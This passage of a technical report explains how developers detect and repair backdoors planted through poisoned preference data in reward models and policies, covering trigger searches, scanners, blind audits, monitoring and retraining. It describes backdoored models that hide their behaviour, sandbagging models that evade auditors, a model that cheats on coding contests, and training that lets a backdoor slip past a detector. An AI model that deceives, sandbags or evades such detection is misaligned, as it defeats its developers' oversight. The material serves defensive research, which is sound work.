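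Fu and colleagues found an average attack success of 22.69 with IPO, about a quarter lower than DPO's 29.96. IPO helps but is far from a solution, and it seems to reduce ordinary performance somewhat. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, Claude rated IPO's dialogue answers above the reference model's 54.5% of the time, compared with 59.88% for DPO's.

Fewer passes through the data also limit the damage, as the experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues showed. The theory behind Trim-K includes the length of training explicitly. If bad labels and the defence together change the gradient by at most $\Delta$, the distance between the attacked and the clean parameters after $T$ steps is at most

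$$\frac{\Delta}{\mu}\Big(1-(1-\eta\mu)^T\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ measures how firmly the data holds the parameters in place. For short training runs, this is roughly $\eta T\Delta$, so halving the number of steps halves the possible damage. For long runs, it levels off at $\Delta/\mu$.

Stopping early works particularly well against a rare trigger because the model learns common patterns first. In the toy reward model trained with simple gradient descent, the 200 poisoned comparisons take more than 20 times as long to reverse the order as the gap on ordinary prompts takes to reach 95% of its final value. A developer who stopped in between would lose very little on ordinary prompts. Real training methods often adjust step sizes to help a model learn rare patterns faster, so the difference in timing is probably smaller in practice.

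The developer would lose more on rare but important subjects. If 200 honest comparisons teach the model an exception for one dangerous combination of drugs, the model learns it no faster than it learns the backdoor. R3M's cap and a median across reward models also slow or block the learning of a pattern that appears in only a few comparisons, whether an attacker or a conscientious specialist put it there. Before choosing one of these methods, a developer should test the model on the rare subjects where correct answers matter most, as well as on its average performance.

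## Testing the trained models and repairing them

When training ends, the developer has a reward model and a policy, and either may contain a backdoor that earlier safeguards missed. The easiest test is to run many kinds of prompt through both models and look for a kind that either model handles badly. Trigger searches and internal inspection come later because they take more work and usually need the models' parameters.

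### Comparing behaviour across kinds of prompt

A test needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000, since $(1-0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$. But if the policy fails on only 60% of triggered prompts, the developer needs about 50,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the policy also answers 1% of ordinary prompts badly, that failure will be hard to notice because it will be one of about 500 bad answers.

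A secret string will practically never turn up. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ different strings of five tokens.

The developer can do much better by sorting the test prompts into groups. Suppose there are 500 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one subject, tone, date or kind of user, and the policy normally fails on 2% of prompts but on 60% of those with the trigger. If the developer investigates every group with at least three failures, a group that matches the trigger has a 99% chance of being investigated, and on average fewer than one other group will reach three failures by chance. This takes 5,000 prompts, a tenth of the random test. For a tone or a date, the developer can also run the same prompts with and without the feature, so that differences in subject don't affect the result.

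Grouping prompts helps only if someone thought of the right group. Random prompts can reveal failures outside the chosen groups, but they can miss rare ones. If 30,000 random prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. A product that answers ten million prompts a day could still give nearly a thousand bad answers daily.

### Comparing the models with trusted ones

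The reward model is easier to test than the policy because it only has to score existing answers. The developer trains a second reward model on comparisons from trusted people, gives both models the same pairs of answers, and looks for groups of prompts where their rankings disagree. Two unpoisoned reward models will sometimes disagree on difficult pairs, but a backdoor should cause disagreement on nearly every pair that has the trigger and a clearly better answer. In the poisoned 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released, the trigger reversed 92.5% of correct rankings, so a test with 20 such pairs would show about 18 or 19 reversals.

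This test can also give an early warning, since a reward model may have a backdoor that PPO has not yet passed on to the policy.

But a reversed ranking doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model that nobody had deliberately poisoned. Rewording the answers without changing their meaning reversed 41% of its correct rankings on HH-RLHF, and adding a stock phrase of praise or warning to each answer reversed 36%. The researchers targeted the words that most affected the score, so ordinary rewording would reverse fewer rankings. Still, a developer who finds a reversal should check whether the trusted model also reverses its ranking of the same pair.

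Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a similar comparison for finished language models. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

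They used 518 groups of ten prompts, similar to those above. One of their backdoors was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for one fictional franchise. The difference for prompts that merely mentioned the franchise was 6.1 standard deviations above the average group's, and the difference for prompts about obsession with fictional franchises in general was 2.7 above. A developer who knew nothing about the trigger could have worked it out from those two groups.

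The method ranks groups, but a person has to interpret them. The top 5% is always 26 groups, whether or not the model is poisoned. The method also needs the suspect model's activations and a suitable clean model. Two models from the 2024 competition described below stood out very clearly when the prompts contained their triggers, which were arbitrary strings. But an arbitrary string has no related subject that would lead to it, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find one from ordinary prompts. Their clean reference for those two models was also a related model that had been trained separately. The reference would handle harmful requests differently even if the other two hadn't been poisoned, and the researchers have no formal way to tell that difference from tampering.

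They also trained a backdoored model to evade the test. The strongest version of this training dropped the telltale group from 1st to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The result is encouraging, but they tried evasion on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Searching for the trigger itself

If the trigger is a secret string, the developer has to search for it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition held that year to find such triggers. The organizers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B with RLHF on the harmlessness data from HH-RLHF and planted a different trigger in each. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. They received the models, the training data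 without the poison, and a clean reward model to measure harm.

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The table gives the clean reward model's average scores, summed over the five models. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Strings added to the questions | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 |
| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

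The winners' strings lowered the score 91% as much as the planted triggers did. The top two teams began by comparing the models with one another. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the teams guessed that poisoned training would change these lists most for the tokens in the trigger. This comparison let the winners narrow 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 in four of the five models. They then tried random combinations of these tokens, keeping each change that made the answers worse. The third team instead generated new strings from its best ones and kept those that made harmful answers more likely.

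Some entrants came close to the planted triggers. The second-placed team found one exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. But for one model, the winners found a string that did more damage than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A successful search therefore shows that a string can break the model's safety training, but not that someone planted it. Several teams had adapted a search method that other researchers designed for attacking ordinary models, so a developer needs to run the same search on a clean model before concluding that a model was poisoned.

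The competition was also easier than real detection. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient. A month before the deadline, they revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Most importantly, the entrants had five models that differed mainly in their poison. A developer usually has only the policy and its earlier versions. Comparing those would show which tokens changed during training, but training on clean data changes tokens too, and the developer would have no similar models to help separate those changes from the poison's effects.

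### Scanners for unknown triggers

Newer scanners don't need the sibling models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, cuts them into short strings, and tests each string for signs of a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that when a trigger is present, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole string.

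*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner was also run on six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt, and it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of them.

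The scanner needs the model's files, which a developer testing its own policy has, but it is less certain to find a backdoor that came from poisoned comparisons. A universal backdoor, whose answers vary with the request, is harder for it to detect. A policy trained with PPO may also have memorised little for the scanner to extract, because only DPO and supervised fine-tuning train the policy on the text of the comparisons. Even training directly on that text doesn't guarantee memorisation, since Haselhorst and colleagues saw only weak signs of it when they tried the scanner on their own backdoored model.

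### Blind audits

In a blind audit, an investigator has to identify a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated this in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, which questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

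| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Access required | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Records of automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| A helper that has the model continue many raw texts | Control over the text that the model continues | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | Control over the text that the model continues | 53.2% |
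| A helper that starts many of the model's answers for it | Control over the text that the model continues | 51.6% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The most useful tools worked without looking inside the model. One of them, in which the investigator had the model write users' messages, worked especially well on a behaviour that resembles a trigger based on the kind of user. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When writing users' messages, however, the model invented users who said they worked for that company, which revealed the condition in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

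Average success rates differed widely depending on how the models were trained. Across all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then been trained not to confess using rewritten conversations. They succeeded only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had then been penalised for confessing, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on these models. Poisoned comparisons contain examples of bad behaviour but no description of it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to auditing models trained on them.

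Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. Ten guesses per audit also leave the developer with many false leads to follow up. A stronger investigator might do better, since failures often came from the investigator rather than its tools. One tool pointed clearly to the programming-contest format, where the model cheated, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

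Observing a model's behaviour may not be enough to detect abilities it hides. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors who could observe only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### Inspecting internal features

A trigger may be easier to detect in a reward model's internal activations than in its scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for triggers with sparse autoencoders of 16,384 features, a kind of tool that *SAFER* also used to screen comparisons. The researchers calculated how much each feature differed between the two answers in each pair. They then used these differences to train a small classifier to distinguish ordinary pairs from pairs in which an alteration had reversed the ranking.

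On the poisoned 7B reward model, the classifier recognised the effect of the trigger with 92.7% accuracy. The same classifier was only 54.3% accurate when it used raw activations, barely better than guessing.

The researchers also tried to undo the reversals without retraining. One method, feature steering, finds the 200 features that the alterations activate most abnormally and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores an answer. Another adds a learned correction to each score. The table shows the results on pairs from HH-RLHF. Before any correction, the reward model ranked all the ordinary pairs correctly and all the triggered ones wrongly.

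| Method | Triggered pairs ranked correctly | Ordinary pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with raw activations | 0.8% | 98.1% |
| Suppressing 200 random features | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Suppressing the 200 selected features | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Learned correction | 21.3% | 97.7% |

Suppressing random features hardly helped, so the selected ones must be related to the backdoor. Suppressing the selected ones also barely changed the reward model's score on a general benchmark, which went from 41.8% to 41.3%. The learned correction was less consistent, repairing 91.5% of the triggered pairs on a dataset about truthfulness but only about a fifth on HH-RLHF.

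The main difficulty is that the researchers trained the classifier and chose the features using pairs that contained the trigger. A developer who has such pairs already knows the trigger and could find it in the data with a text search. The method would be far more useful if a classifier trained on known alterations also caught unknown ones. On the unpoisoned Skywork model, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% with stock phrases it hadn't seen, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording. The researchers didn't test whether it would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor. For now, the steering results are more useful as evidence about repair than about detection.

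Working backwards from the bad behaviour to its trigger is also difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They looked for changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. This revealed the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. Investigators may also look for a trigger's signal in the wrong place. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model in which a planted phrase switches the output from English to French. Language tests on the middle and later layers still classified the text as English, even though the model was about to write French.

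*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that no defender can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. An ordinary model changes its behaviour in response to countless phrases, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and a backdoor differs from these only in being harmful. The activation-matching results are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since that method located several backdoors without any information about their purpose. But it produced a list of unusual subjects, and a person still had to decide which were harmful. A developer can make that decision more easily by writing down beforehand which failures would matter most, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code.

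### Monitoring after release

A released product receives far more prompts than any test includes. If it receives ten million a day, a trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts will appear about a thousand times a day, compared with about three times in a test of 30,000 prompts. A developer who groups live prompts the same way as the test prompts can therefore find failures on much rarer subjects, but only after some users have encountered them.

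An automatic monitor can check the model's activations while it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when backdoored models were about to misbehave, even if the classifiers' training examples were unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The models came from controlled experiments. Even with such a high score, most alarms can be false. If a monitor catches 99% of the thousand triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 101,000 alarms a day, of which 990 are correct. As with filters for training data, the developer has to look for patterns among the alarms.

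Monitoring is also the only realistic way to catch a secret string in use, because the attacker eventually has to type it. A single harmful answer to a prompt containing an odd piece of text is enough to start an investigation. The developer can add the text to other requests to see whether it reliably causes the failure, then block it while preparing a repair.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
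|---|---|---|
| Remove the source's data and retrain | Records of who supplied what, and a clean model to start from | Costs the most, and leaves poison from any accomplices |
| Add honest comparisons that contain the trigger | The trigger | May fix only the trigger that the developer knows |
| Fine-tune further on clean data | Only the model | Often leaves the backdoor in place |
| Edit the model | The parameters, and a way to find the responsible features | May block one route to the failure and leave another |

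Removing the source's data and retraining is the most dependable repair because the new model is never trained on the poisoned data. If the developer used PPO, they have to train a new reward model and then use it to train a new policy, starting from a model that predates the poison. If they start from the old policy and also use it as the frozen reference, the KL penalty will keep the new policy close to a model that contains the backdoor. If they also used the poisoned preferred answers for supervised fine-tuning, they have to repeat that stage too.

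Adding honest comparisons with the trigger takes fewer resources and works well with removal. In the worked example, it takes 2,000 honest comparisons with the trigger to bring the gap back to 0.76. If the developer first removes 180 of the 200 poisoned comparisons, 200 honest ones are enough. To repair a policy trained with PPO, the developer must also include the trigger in the PPO training prompts, because a better reward model can't correct answers the policy never generates.

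Developers can fine-tune a model further without knowing the trigger, but this often fails to remove the backdoor because the new training data may not contain the trigger. In the toy reward model, the parameter $b$ holds the backdoor, and clean comparisons without the trigger never change it, however many the developer adds. In a large model, clean training may weaken a backdoor by accident, but nothing in the training ensures that it will.

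### Whether the failure comes back

The best-known study of whether backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. As Haselhorst and colleagues summarise it, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. A developer who finds failures using prompts that lack the trigger, trains them away and tests with similar prompts may therefore see an improvement while the backdoor remains.

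Later results both support and qualify this finding. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also survived later clean training, as did a little of GPT-4o's accidental misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. This method changes the model's activations in ways that encourage bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. The changes are meant to recreate the trigger's effect inside the model, so developers don't have to find the right prompt. Ordinary safety training therefore doesn't dependably clean a model, but specialised training can lower the risk, at least in the models tested so far.

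Editing has also worked in particular cases, such as feature steering in the poisoned reward model and model merging in *BadJudge*. But a developer who edits the features that best detect a trigger could leave the failure intact. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switches the language. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control what the model did next. Removing certain features further along the path from the trigger to the output did suppress the switch.

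Editing a reward model also doesn't repair a policy already trained with the unedited version. The developer has to retrain the policy or edit it separately.

After any repair, the developer should test more than the original trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off harmful answers in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The test also has to be large enough to detect a backdoor that has been weakened but not removed. If 0.41% of triggered answers are still bad, as they were for GPT-4o with the coding prompt, the developer needs about 730 triggered prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The test is worth repeating after every later round of training, in case that round strengthens what remains of the backdoor.

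### How records limit the choice

Suppose the monitors reveal a backdoor, and the developer finds 180 poisoned comparisons by searching for its trigger. If the records show that one annotator supplied them, the developer can remove all 4,000 of that person's comparisons, including 20 poisoned ones that the search missed. This discards 3,800 honest judgements, just under a tenth of the dataset, which is usually an acceptable loss. Without the records, the developer can delete only the 180 and must hope that honest comparisons containing the trigger outweigh the remaining 20.

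If the records name only the vendor, a developer has to either remove everything the vendor supplied, which might be half of the data, or keep it and trust whoever was responsible for the poison. Some public datasets have no annotator identifiers, so a developer who trained on one can either remove the whole dataset or search it comparison by comparison.

The developer also needs to know which models were trained on the comparisons. These may include several reward models, a rubric writer or an AI rater, and each may have labelled data for later models. If the developer retrains only the policy, one of the other models could reintroduce the same preference. The record should therefore link every model to the data and models that helped train it.

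Old versions of the models matter as much as the data. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about a day because it still had the previous version. A developer with a clean version can restore it immediately and retrain without hurry. A company that adapted someone else's model may have neither the original comparisons nor an earlier version. Without them, it can only fine-tune or edit the model further, and those repairs are the hardest to verify.
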